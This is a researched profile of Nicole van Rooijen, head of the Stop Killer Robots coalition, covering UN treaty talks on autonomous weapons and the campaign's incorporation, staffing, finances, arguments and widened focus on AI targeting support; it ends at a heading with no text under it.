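# Nicole van Rooijen, Executive Director of Stop Killer Robots

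## From the Red Cross to Stop Killer Robots

Nicole van Rooijen is the Executive Director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. She took the post in January 2025 after a career at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that helps people affected by war. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, the coalition has more than 300 member organisations and academic partners, active in over 75 countries. Van Rooijen runs its strategy and operations from Geneva and answers to a steering committee of twelve member organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The coalition formed in 2012, and the debate she joined has its own vocabulary and rather unusual rules of procedure.

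### The weapons and the forum

An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Campaigners call it a "killer robot". The person who activates it may set limits in advance, such as the kind of target, the area and the length of the mission, but the weapon's sensors and software determine which vehicle or person it strikes, and when. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones whose pilots choose each target, and decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for people to approve.

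States have spent years working on the exact wording in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), whose chair keeps an evolving draft of elements for an international instrument. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target, so a state could not escape the rules by pointing to the officer who programmed the mission. Despite the word "lethal" in the name, a system also counts if an army can use it merely to damage objects or injure people. The group can still modify the description and exclude certain types of system.

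In September 2026 the states agreed on a definition, though the text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared. It is unclear whether anyone has already used such a weapon. The UN and the ICRC could not confirm any use when journalists asked them in August 2026 (Burkhalter, *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, 2026). There are reports of Ukrainian drones with AI on board and of American use of AI to identify targets in the Middle East, but a person may still have been in control.

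The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's full title, as given in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), refers to weapons that may be excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is a framework to which the parties add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol, for instance, bans lasers designed to blind people, and rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The expert group does only preparatory work. The parties make the decisions at their regular meetings and at a review conference every five years.

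They take those decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects, however many are in favour. The experts draft on the same principle. Their text opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state can provisionally accept one paragraph and still block the whole text over another. A dispute over one word can be enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia refused to accept "negotiate" in the final report of the review conference. The conference therefore did not launch treaty negotiations. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can pass a resolution by majority. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for one on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, but such resolutions are not binding.

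A serious argument for consensus is that rules matter most if the states that build the weapons accept them. Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. But the consensus rule also lets these powerful states block any treaty or hold out for one that requires little of them.

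### What a treaty would contain, and the 2026 deadline

Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach. They would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or acceptably, and limit how armies use the rest. A state might expect to keep, for example, an air-defence system that fires only at incoming missiles, within a fixed area and under supervision.

Much of the disagreement is about what the ban should cover. The *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* and the ICRC president asked states to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. It also described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that states must not cross. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on where, when and for how long they operate, the types of target and the scale of force, along with human supervision and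 a way to intervene and switch them off.

The expert group's December 2025 draft has the same two-part structure but a narrower ban. GGE on LAWS would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, that have effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, or that are otherwise incapable of lawful use. These prohibitions stay close to existing international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and protects civilians. The draft forbids attacks on civilians but contains no general ban on weapons that target people. Its regulatory part requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should meet by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of attacks, among other measures. A state could therefore support "a two-tier treaty" that differs greatly from the one the ICRC or the campaign wants.

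ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued the joint call in October 2023, as Spoljaric (2025) later recalled in *Preserving human control over the use of force*. They asked world leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. They accepted that international humanitarian law already governs all weapons, but argued that, without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how its general rules apply to autonomous ones, so new rules should clarify the law as well as strengthen it. A government that does not want a treaty can start from the same premise and conclude that existing law is enough.

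Everyone working on the issue, including van Rooijen, came to measure progress against that date. It was ambitious, given that talks under the CCW had been going on since 2014 without turning into negotiations. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026 (Euronews, 2026), they asked states to begin negotiations, no longer to finish them by the end of the year. In the text published by the ICRC, they called the coming review conference the clearest available path to negotiations and warned that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since 2023.

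### Her years at the ICRC

Van Rooijen thus moved between two organisations that already wanted much the same binding treaty, with both prohibitions and restrictions. Her published biographies do not mention the 2023 appeal, and there is no basis for crediting her with a part in it. The campaign instead stresses her field experience.

She worked in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan before moving to Geneva. In its biography of her, Stop Killer Robots lists these places directly after describing her service with the ICRC, so they were probably ICRC postings, although it does not say so. It also gives no dates or job titles for them. The dates matter because a delegate in Afghanistan before the Taliban returned to power in 2021 dealt with a different war and different authorities from one who arrived afterwards.

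Her last position at the ICRC was Head of Protection for the Asia-Pacific region. The ICRC's *Protection* page describes protection as advocating for the rights that people affected by conflict hold under the Geneva Conventions, reducing the vulnerability of those at risk, and working to ensure that those fighting meet their obligations under international humanitarian law. The ICRC separately provides material assistance such as food, water and medical care. Natalie Klein-Kelly, another ICRC manager, mentions two examples of protection work, visiting detainees and restoring contact between separated relatives, in IHSA's *Natalie Klein-Kelly Member Profile*, an entry in a humanitarian studies association's directory. Delegates also take allegations of unlawful conduct to the army or armed group responsible, usually in confidence, because the ICRC depends on the trust of all sides for its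 access.

Someone in charge of protection for a whole region would presumably oversee such work across many countries more than carry it out. There is no detailed public record of what van Rooijen herself did. Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director* described her focus as safeguarding civilians, both on the ground and in high-level negotiations, but did not name the negotiations or the parties. The ICRC's habit of confidentiality may partly explain the lack of detail.

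The length of her service at the ICRC is a little uncertain. The campaign's staff page and its announcement both give it as "over a decade", while she puts it at "over 15 years" in her first-person *Real Stories* profile for Stop Killer Robots. The two figures are compatible, and hers is more specific. It would mean she joined by about the beginning of 2010, but confirming it would take a dated record from the ICRC.

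She holds master's degrees in International Politics and Human Geography, but her biographies don't include the universities or years. *Nicole van Rooijen*, a speaker biography from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), an American coalition of investors, lists the same countries and degrees. Most of its wording is identical to the campaign's, so it is poor independent confirmation. The public account of her career before 2025 in effect comes from her and her present employer. Nothing in it looks implausible, but nobody outside the campaign appears to have added to it.

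### The appointment

The campaign advertised for a new director in late summer 2024. *Join our team* (Jones, 2024) set an application deadline of 6 September, about four months before van Rooijen started. The accompanying *Job Description* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) offered an extendable one-year, full-time contract, preferably in Geneva or within easy reach of it. The director would raise money, which came first in the list of duties, lead the strategy towards treaty negotiations, represent the campaign as its "primary spokesperson", manage a remote team and supervise the budget.

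The steering committee wanted at least five years' experience each of managing a team and influencing policy, an excellent fundraising record, and knowledge of disarmament, international humanitarian law and technology. Van Rooijen's known career fits some of these requirements very well, since she had long experience of humanitarian law in conflict zones and had held a senior post at an organisation that governments take seriously. Her biographies mention no earlier job in a campaigning organisation, no fundraising and no specialist work on weapons technology. Short professional biographies leave a lot out, so she may have had this experience, but on the available evidence the committee chose a humanitarian practitioner rather than a career campaigner.

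Her new role was considerably different. An ICRC delegate who wants a commander to obey the law normally raises the matter in private and keeps it confidential, whereas the head of a campaign has to criticise governments publicly and attract press coverage. Both jobs involve persuading states to accept limits on how they fight, and Stop Killer Robots drew on this continuity when it announced her appointment. It presented her as the leader for "a new era" and argued that the events of 2024 had shown the humanitarian consequences of reducing human control in conflict. The campaign also mentioned surveillance, policing and border control, so its concerns already extended beyond the battlefield when she arrived.

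Van Rooijen gave her reasons in a statement for the announcement. She said that her field experience had taught her "the human cost of war", and she concluded that states and armed groups must follow existing law more closely and that new law must keep pace with technology in both military and police operations. The first conclusion is standard ICRC doctrine, and the second is the campaign's own demand. By including the police, she went further than international humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict.

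In the first-person profile, she told Stop Killer Robots that after years of involvement in conflicts, one comes to see something absurd in them, because wars are easy to start and hard to end, and civilians suffer most. She still expects wars to continue, and wants those who fight them to follow the law and use means they can justify. In her view, autonomous weapons cross a fundamental ethical line. She said she chose this campaign because she wanted an organisation that "truly makes a difference", shared her values and promoted inclusivity, and she praised the people she had found there.

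These reasons sound sincere but are fairly general, and she gave them in material the campaign produced to introduce her to its supporters. They do not explain why she left the ICRC when she did, or whether a particular event in the field drew her attention to autonomous weapons. A year later, in her message for the Stop Killer Robots annual report, she recalled that technology was already advancing at an extraordinary pace when she arrived, and wrote that what had once felt like a distant dystopia had become "a present-day reality".

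She was still in the post in November 2026, when Løvold quoted her as Executive Director. If her contract followed the advertised terms, the steering committee must have extended it at least once. The job description also included completing the campaign's incorporation as a Swiss non-profit.

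## An independent organisation in Geneva

The campaign needed that incorporation because, for more than ten years, it had no legal existence of its own. It was an agreement between organisations to work together, so some of them had to hold its money, sign its contracts and lead its staff. By the end of 2025 it did these things itself, through an association in Geneva. Van Rooijen managed most of the practical change, but the plan existed before she became director.

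### A campaign run by its members

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. They opened it to NGOs, community groups and professional associations willing to work for a ban. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator, until March 2021, according to her staff profile there, *Mary Wareham*. She had previously helped coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

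Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, but by Wareham's last year another founding member, Mines Action Canada, managed most of the money. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), which covers the year to March 2021, calls Mines Action Canada the campaign's "fiscal and legal sponsor". A fiscal sponsor is a registered body that receives and spends funds for an unregistered group. When Wareham left, responsibility for coordination changed, but Mines Action Canada remained the sponsor.

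The new coordinating organisation was Article 36, a small British group specialising in weapons policy that had also helped to found the campaign. Richard Moyes, one of its directors, became Campaign Coordinator. He gave more of the leadership to the campaign's managers for outreach, government relations and media, under the slogan "one voice, many faces". The staff grew to eight in his first year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024). Outside the campaign's own publications, a UK Parliament transcript records him introducing himself to a parliamentary committee as the campaign's coordinator.

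Moyes stepped down in January 2024. Ousman Noor's time as Government Relations Manager ended the same month, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Members of the steering committee then coordinated the staff, and the campaign's reports name no interim director. Van Rooijen therefore took over a team that had worked for a year without an individual leader. The campaign's work that year included a forum in Vienna in April 2024, with 38 speakers, held alongside an Austrian government conference that 144 states attended.

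Wareham and Moyes had both worked for organisations with seats on the steering committee. Van Rooijen came from outside the coalition, which probably made her more independent of any one member, but she had more to learn about how the members worked together.

### From a dormant association to a working one

The legal change took about two years, and it is easy to misdate because the campaign has used the word "incorporation" for different stages of it. According to the 2025 accounts published by Stop Killer Robots, the Swiss association dates from 2023. It remained dormant throughout 2024, with no funds, staff or activities. The association existed legally while Mines Action Canada still handled the campaign's finances and personnel, which is why the 2024 job description referred only to finalising the incorporation.

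According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024*, which covers the year to March 2025, the remaining steps were to move financial administration to the Swiss association during 2025 and to have the association run independently from the first quarter of 2026. The association started operating earlier, in August 2025. RSM, a Swiss accounting and audit firm, now keeps its books.

Others had decided that Stop Killer Robots should become a Swiss association, and had created the legal entity, more than a year before van Rooijen arrived. She turned the entity into an employer and budget holder, apparently a few months ahead of the published timetable. This is useful work, though it would be hard for an outsider to say how much of it she did personally.

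In its annual report, the campaign claimed "full legal, administrative, and financial autonomy" by the end of 2025. Van Rooijen was a little more cautious in her message for the report. She wrote of significant progress towards a smooth transition and planned to strengthen governance further in 2026. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch still described itself on its donation page as fiscal sponsor of the campaign's charitable programme. Human Rights Watch is tax-exempt in the United States, so the arrangement may simply be convenient for American donors.

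Independence lets the campaign receive grants directly, hire people in its own name and answer to donors for its own accounts. The campaign must also now manage the payroll, compliance and financial reporting that its former host, Mines Action Canada, used to handle. In 2025 and 2026 this work competed for the director's time with preparations for the CCW review conference. The separation was also a large change for Mines Action Canada, which spent $1,834,096 on Stop Killer Robots in the year to March 2025, nearly three-quarters of its total expenditure, according to its *Biennial Report*.

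Geneva is an obvious place for the office because the CCW meets there. The international campaigns against nuclear weapons and landmines also have their headquarters in the city. The campaign placed its first Government Relations Manager there in September 2020, before it had an association or a director in Geneva.

### Who decides what

The steering committee acts as the board. It consists of member organisations, each represented by one or two people. Stop Killer Robots (2023) called it the campaign's "principal leadership and decision-making body" when inviting new organisations to join. The committee plans strategy, develops policy, and oversees admissions to the coalition, small grants and personnel matters. At the time of the invitation, members met online once a month and held an annual strategy retreat. Each also had to serve on a subcommittee, such as finance or human resources,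 and contribute to international campaigning.

According to the Stop Killer Robots job description, the director prepares the annual budget with the committee's finance subcommittee. She speaks for the campaign herself and must also ensure that campaigners from different regions and backgrounds represent it. For example, Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice-chair, spoke to the *New York Times* in 2025.

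The director develops strategy and the committee has the final say, so it is difficult to credit van Rooijen alone with a change of direction. When she announced the campaign's wider remit, she attributed the decision to Stop Killer Robots as a whole. The committee presumably approved it, but the public documents do not show who proposed it or whether anyone objected. The committee's terms of reference, which cover its selection and decision-making, are available only on request.

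The member organisations do most of the national campaigning. In 2025, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI for more than 200 visitors and won another parliamentary signature for the campaign's treaty pledge. Colombian campaigners organised a workshop in Bogotá for members of Congress and their technical teams. The international staff support such work with money, materials and contacts, and bring campaigners to UN meetings. They sponsored 19 campaigners to attend consultations in New York in May 2025. Members do not need van Rooijen's permission to lobby their own governments, so she may have little to do with the coalition's results in any one country.

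The committee itself has changed on her watch. It had nine organisations at the end of 2025:

- Amnesty International
- Article 36
- Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, from Nigeria
- Human Rights Watch
- International Committee for Robot Arms Control
- Mines Action Canada
- PAX, from the Netherlands
- Protection, based in Egypt and France
- SEHLAC, a Latin American and Caribbean network

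In May 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Join our Steering Committee* invited applications for three more places. It sought experience in fields including digital rights, AI, international law, media and the protection of civilians. By October 2026 the campaign's website listed twelve organisations, including the new members Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. Privacy International investigates government surveillance, so its arrival fits the campaign's growing interest in how armies and police forces use personal data. Mines Action Canada and Article 36 kept their seats, and the former hosts still help to govern the campaign.

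### A small staff in several countries

Van Rooijen inherited a team of seven, according to the January 2025 staff page of Stop Killer Robots. Four worked on communications, outreach and logistics. The other three formed Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm, which tracks weapons systems and the positions of all 193 UN member states on a treaty. Most of the seven worked from Canada, Britain, the United States, Ireland, India and South Africa, but the page does not list a base for everyone.

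The most significant known appointment under van Rooijen was Elizabeth Minor, who became Head of Policy in August 2025, when the Swiss association started operating. Minor came from Article 36, which she had represented at the campaign's events on autonomous weapons in 2020 and 2021. She had also worked on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, where she and her colleagues pushed successfully for provisions on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated environments. She knew the campaign well and seems to have filled a gap in van Rooijen's own known experience.

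Others took on broader titles. Clare Conboy, who joined in 2018 and ran media and communications when van Rooijen arrived, became Head of Campaigns and Partnerships. According to *Our team*, an earlier version of Stop Killer Robots' staff page, Isabelle Jones moved from managing outreach to Head of Government Relations and Advocacy, based in New York. Van Rooijen thus had three senior colleagues with distinct areas of work, which looks more like the management of an ordinary NGO than the earlier arrangement under a coordinator from a member organisation.

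In summer 2026, Stop Killer Robots advertised the government relations post, this time in Geneva, with a deadline of 3 August. The new head would lead its diplomacy with governments and UN agencies and report to van Rooijen. The advertisement gave no reason for the vacancy. Even a quick appointment would have left the new head only about three months before the review conference in November.

The October 2026 staff page listed six people: van Rooijen, Minor, Conboy, Salena Barry for international communications, Charlotte Akin for programmes and engagement, and Oliver Wood, a communications consultant. It listed no researchers or government relations staff, but staff pages are often out of date and can omit current staff. Barry, Conboy and Minor lived in London and Akin in Ontario. Van Rooijen was the only person the page listed in Geneva, so the independent secretariat still worked largely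 remotely, though its legal address was in Switzerland.

### The first accounts

The association's first accounts run to 31 December 2025. It received about CHF 1.199 million: CHF 721,000 in donations, CHF 478,000 in grants and CHF 475 from sales. Its expenses were about CHF 481,000. The largest were media and communications (CHF 111,000), staff (CHF 106,000), support for national programmes (CHF 68,000), and research and monitoring (CHF 53,000). After a small financial gain, the surplus was CHF 734,763.

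These figures cover only about five months of activity, so a surplus of over 60% of income is less remarkable than it would be for a campaign in a normal year. Donors often pay for a year or more in advance, so much of the money may already have been meant for 2026. Some may also have been unspent campaign funds that Mines Action Canada passed on, although the accounts do not identify any such transfer. At the association's rate of spending in those five months, the surplus would last seven or eight months, which gave van Rooijen some security for the year of the review conference.

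The staff figure of CHF 106,000 is also hard to interpret, because it is low for five months of a team with a director in Geneva and several people in London. Mines Action Canada may still have paid some salaries during the handover, or the association may have recorded some people's pay under communications and research. Multiplying the figure by twelve-fifths would therefore not give a reliable annual wage bill.

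Mines Action Canada's accounts show that it spent $1.83 million on the campaign in the year to March 2025, or around CHF 1.1 million if the figure is in Canadian dollars, as seems likely. From August to December, the association spent at an annual rate of nearly CHF 1.2 million. This suggests that independence did not immediately make the campaign much bigger or smaller, but the evidence is weak because the autumn includes the UN General Assembly and the annual CCW meeting. RSM prepared the 2025 statement under Swiss accounting law, and the annual report does not mention a separate audit.

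### Who pays for it

Most of the money comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, an umbrella foundation that lets donors give without setting up foundations of their own. The campaign disclosed in its 2020–21 report that most of its funding came from an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva, who gave through this foundation. Later reports name only the foundation. The same people may still be the main donors, but the published accounts do not show whether they are.

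There is no evidence that these donors have influenced the campaign's positions, but relying heavily on one funding channel is a financial risk. The campaign knew this when van Rooijen arrived, and its stated priority for 2025 was to find more donors and secure multi-year funding. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, had also paid for outreach and advocacy before then.

She has had some success. By October 2026 the campaign's website named the City of Geneva and the Canton of Geneva as donors alongside the foundation. Neither is listed as a funder in the campaign's annual reports up to March 2025. The campaign has not published the amounts. It also started a Substack newsletter in late 2025, partly to attract small donations, and reported that this had worked, but gave no figure. Online donations in 2020–21 had come to only US$670.

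### More members, smaller grants

The coalition had grown to 301 organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025. The table shows its growth since Wareham left and the small grants it gave members for their own projects. The figures come from Stop Killer Robots' annual reports, including *Annual Report 2022* (2024).

| Date | Member organisations | Countries | Small grants over the preceding year |
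|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2021 | 174 | 66 | $425,100 |
| March 2022 | 183 | 66 | $417,000 |
| March 2023 | 232 | 70 | $309,200 |
| March 2024 | 253 | 70 | $224,900 |
| March 2025 | 274 | 71 | $232,280 |
| December 2025 | 301 | 76 | No comparable figure |

Twenty-seven organisations joined the coalition in the last nine months of 2025, more than in either of the two preceding years. Growth thus sped up somewhat under van Rooijen, but it was fastest in the year to March 2023, when Moyes was coordinator. The number of members is also a crude measure of strength, because a local peace group counts the same as Avaaz, an online campaigning network that reports nearly 69 million members of its own.

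Grants fell by almost half between 2020–21 and 2024–25 while membership rose by more than half, so there was much less campaign money per member. Nearly all of the fall in grants came before van Rooijen took over. The new association spent CHF 68,000 on national programmes in its first five months, which is not a sign of a quick recovery.

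## Her case for a treaty and the wider remit

Van Rooijen set out her case for a treaty mainly in May and June 2025, in a speech at the UN in New York and two interviews. She then announced in her message for the 2025 annual report that the campaign would also work on military software that helps people choose targets. Several of her arguments against autonomous weapons also apply to that software.

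### The speech in New York

Ninety-six states attended the first international meeting at UN headquarters in New York specifically on autonomous weapons, held on 12 and 13 May 2025. The General Assembly had requested it in a December 2024 resolution. Delegates discussed law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, but they had no mandate to negotiate. The main military powers attended, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel among the first day's speakers.

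Van Rooijen's task that day was to summarise 29 submissions to the UN Secretary-General from regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. Much of the speech, published as Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report* (2025), therefore reports other people's arguments. She ended with principles she said the submissions shared, including meaningful human control, human accountability and a legally binding treaty. She seems to overstate the agreement on a treaty, since by her own account views in industry varied, and some companies supported clearer standards, which need not mean a treaty. Still, the principles closely match the campaign's programme, so it is reasonable to treat them as her own position.

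She was more direct in the interviews. In UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*, she called the emerging agreement on a two-tier approach a "huge improvement", but saw it as a problem that states were still only consulting. They had not yet agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon or how to write "meaningful human control" into law.

### What she objects to

Her most basic objection is moral. A machine cannot recognise a person as someone with rights, so it should not decide whether that person lives or dies. The headline of *SWITZERLAND*, her June interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, calls such decisions "morally unjustifiable". In her profile for Stop Killer Robots, she said that allowing them would be "the end of our humanity".

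A soldier about to shoot can understand that the target is a human being, and may hesitate or notice an attempt to surrender, while an autonomous weapon only processes sensor readings. On this view, better sensors would not solve the problem, because even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would kill people without anyone having decided to kill them in particular. Technical progress therefore doesn't weaken the objection, but no test result could persuade someone who doesn't share its moral premise.

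Her concern about data follows from this. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a set of characteristics that its makers or users have chosen to represent a target. The profile of a tank might include its shape and heat. A profile of a person has to rely on characteristics such as appearance, movement or biometric data, and the weapon acts on the match. The campaign calls this digital dehumanisation. *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds, defines the term as reducing humans to data that others then use to make decisions or take actions affecting their lives. An automated decision on a welfare claim could also fit that definition. The campaign places autonomous weapons among the most severe cases.

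Van Rooijen also made a more practical argument about the danger to civilians. She reported researchers' warnings that AI systems lack the contextual judgement that the laws of war require, can misread complex surroundings, and may behave in ways their designers did not foresee. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding animals or a soldier trying to surrender, and telling them apart can depend on details that no profile includes. She told UN News that the systems were also becoming cheaper, so both states and armed groups could acquire them, and that the consequences of inaction would worsen with delay.

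On accountability, she argues that if operators cannot fully understand what a weapon is likely to do, they cannot prevent an unlawful attack, and it may be impossible to hold them responsible for one. Victims could then be left without justice or reparations. This seems right for some criminal cases, since prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused intended or knew. It is less convincing as a general claim, because a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon into a town is blameworthy, and the state remains responsible for its armed forces. In *Box V* (March 2026), Stop Killer Robots itself welcomed a passage in the expert group's draft under which responsibility cannot pass to machines.

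Van Rooijen also expects the weapons to spread to policing and borders. In the speech, she relayed Amnesty International's argument that police weapons are almost always meant for use against people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would in effect keep them out of policing. A treaty would then not need a separate chapter on the police. The argument for such a ban draws on human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war, as Human Rights Watch noted in a 2025 report on these weapons.

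### The word "lethal" and the two forums

Van Rooijen told CIVICUS that the campaign leaves out the word "lethal," which is in the name of the UN's expert group, because an autonomous weapon can do serious harm without killing anyone. A police drone that fires rubber bullets or tear gas at a crowd would be an example. A treaty that covered only lethal systems might also let a manufacturer avoid the rules by describing a weapon as less lethal.

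She wants the General Assembly and the CCW to work together. The CCW has the detailed draft and years of expert discussion, which she credits with laying a strong foundation. But it decides by consensus, and dozens of UN members have never joined. The General Assembly includes every UN member and can more easily discuss human rights and policing as well as war. After the New York meeting, Stop Killer Robots asked states to meet there again and to adopt a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. However, a reluctant government could use the work in one forum as a reason to do nothing in the other.

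### Is existing law enough?

In her annual report message, van Rooijen wrote that autonomous weapons have no agreed definition, "let alone a binding international framework governing their development, deployment, or use". No binding international rules have been written specifically for these weapons, but international humanitarian law already covers them, and the dispute is about whether its general rules are enough. Those rules require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. Stop Killer Robots (2026) itself reminded the expert group in March 2026 that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to review new weapons.

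During the New York meeting, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the US defense department was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine has no fear or desire for revenge and need not fire first to protect itself, so it might eventually commit fewer crimes than soldiers do. If that proved true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

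The philosopher Vincent Müller is also sceptical of some common objections to autonomous weapons in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He accepts that telling combatants from civilians is hard, but points out that telling a warship from a civilian ship is easy. The legal objection therefore shows only that armies should not use autonomous weapons where they would break the law. On dignity, Müller cites Amanda Sharkey, a critic of these weapons, who advises against relying on that argument alone because other weapons violate dignity too.

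Governments also have military reasons to want autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone that can finish its attack alone far more useful. Incoming missiles can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. In 2026 Roger Wicker, the chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, promoted a new military command for unmanned systems as a way to "embrace 21st century warfare", as Common Dreams reported. A government that expects its enemies to have autonomous weapons will not easily give them up.

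The campaign's proposal answers part of this, because it would let armies keep systems that attack objects if people understand how they work and can limit where and for how long they operate. Müller's warship and the incoming missile could both remain lawful targets. The two sides disagree over the proposed ban on weapons that target people, which would apply even to weapons under human control. Arkin's claim is a prediction about future machines, and the evidence for it in crowded, changing places is weak. More information does not necessarily help. Privacy International warns in *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* that biased or poor-quality data can increase the risk of misidentifying people.

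The ICRC has perhaps the best reply on the law. According to its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. The existing rules depend on someone being able to judge a particular attack. They do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets, or over how large an area, before that judgement becomes meaningless. Weapons reviews do not settle this, since each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results. The United States conducts such reviews but has not ratified the protocol that requires them.

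Some governments say they want human involvement anyway, but a promise they can withdraw is weaker than a treaty obligation. In February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop AI weapons that operate without human involvement (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). At the time, the department was pressing the AI company Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out using its AI in such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the department's rejection of those terms as a sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

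Van Rooijen tends to attribute the opposition to power and money. In the annual report, she urged states to reject a future in which "hegemonic powers dictate terms" and technology "serves profit rather than people". This is her interpretation of the opponents' motives. Arms companies do profit from the lack of rules, and strong armies have an advantage to protect, but having an interest in the outcome doesn't make them wrong. Officials may also sincerely believe that autonomy will save their soldiers' lives or that existing law is adequate.

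### From weapons to the "pipeline of harm"

Van Rooijen also announced the wider remit in the annual report message. She wrote that the campaign had originally worked only on autonomous weapons and had now added decision-support systems, AI that helps armies find targets, and the wider "automation of harm" by armies and armed groups. Her reason was that armies were already using such technology with few constraints, which was contributing to significant harm to civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons remained the campaign's primary objective.

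The report's new mission statement has the same order of priorities. Its first sentence is about the treaty, and its second supports "legal and other norms" that would keep people in control of force, resist the treatment of humans as data and limit the harm that automation does. The campaign had already used the same wording in its appeal to investors in September 2025. Even earlier, when the campaign introduced her to its supporters, Van Rooijen said she was worried about how companies and governments exploit personal data to exert control and manipulate behaviour.

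She describes autonomous weapons as the end of a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. The data is then misused for control and fed into algorithms that can eventually target people. She adds that the campaign does not aim to be the expert at every stage, but wants to bring the debates on civilian and military AI together.

Gaza is a fairly well-documented example, though the Israeli army disputes parts of it. The first stage is surveillance of the population, including its phones and communications. Computers then store and analyse the data. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) alleges that Microsoft, Google, Palantir and other companies may have contributed to Israel's capacity to do this.

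In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, that a system known as Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's rating. A second tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

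If the report is right, a person's phone habits helped put him on a list, and a strike on his home could also kill his family. But an officer approved the target and a pilot or another operator carried out the attack, so a treaty on weapons that attack without human intervention would not have applied at any stage. This gap is the strongest reason for the wider remit. If armies can meet the demand for human control with 20 seconds of approval, a treaty might change less than campaigners hope.

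The war in Iran in 2026 made the question more urgent. According to the Amnesty statement, the United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. The Malay Mail (2026) reported that Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice-chair, thought they had likely used AI to find targets and asked how thoroughly people had reviewed the lists. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear exactly how US forces were using Maven, their AI-enabled targeting system. Such systems can also give commanders more information before they decide, and the number of strikes alone does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

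### Investors, a summit and a joint statement

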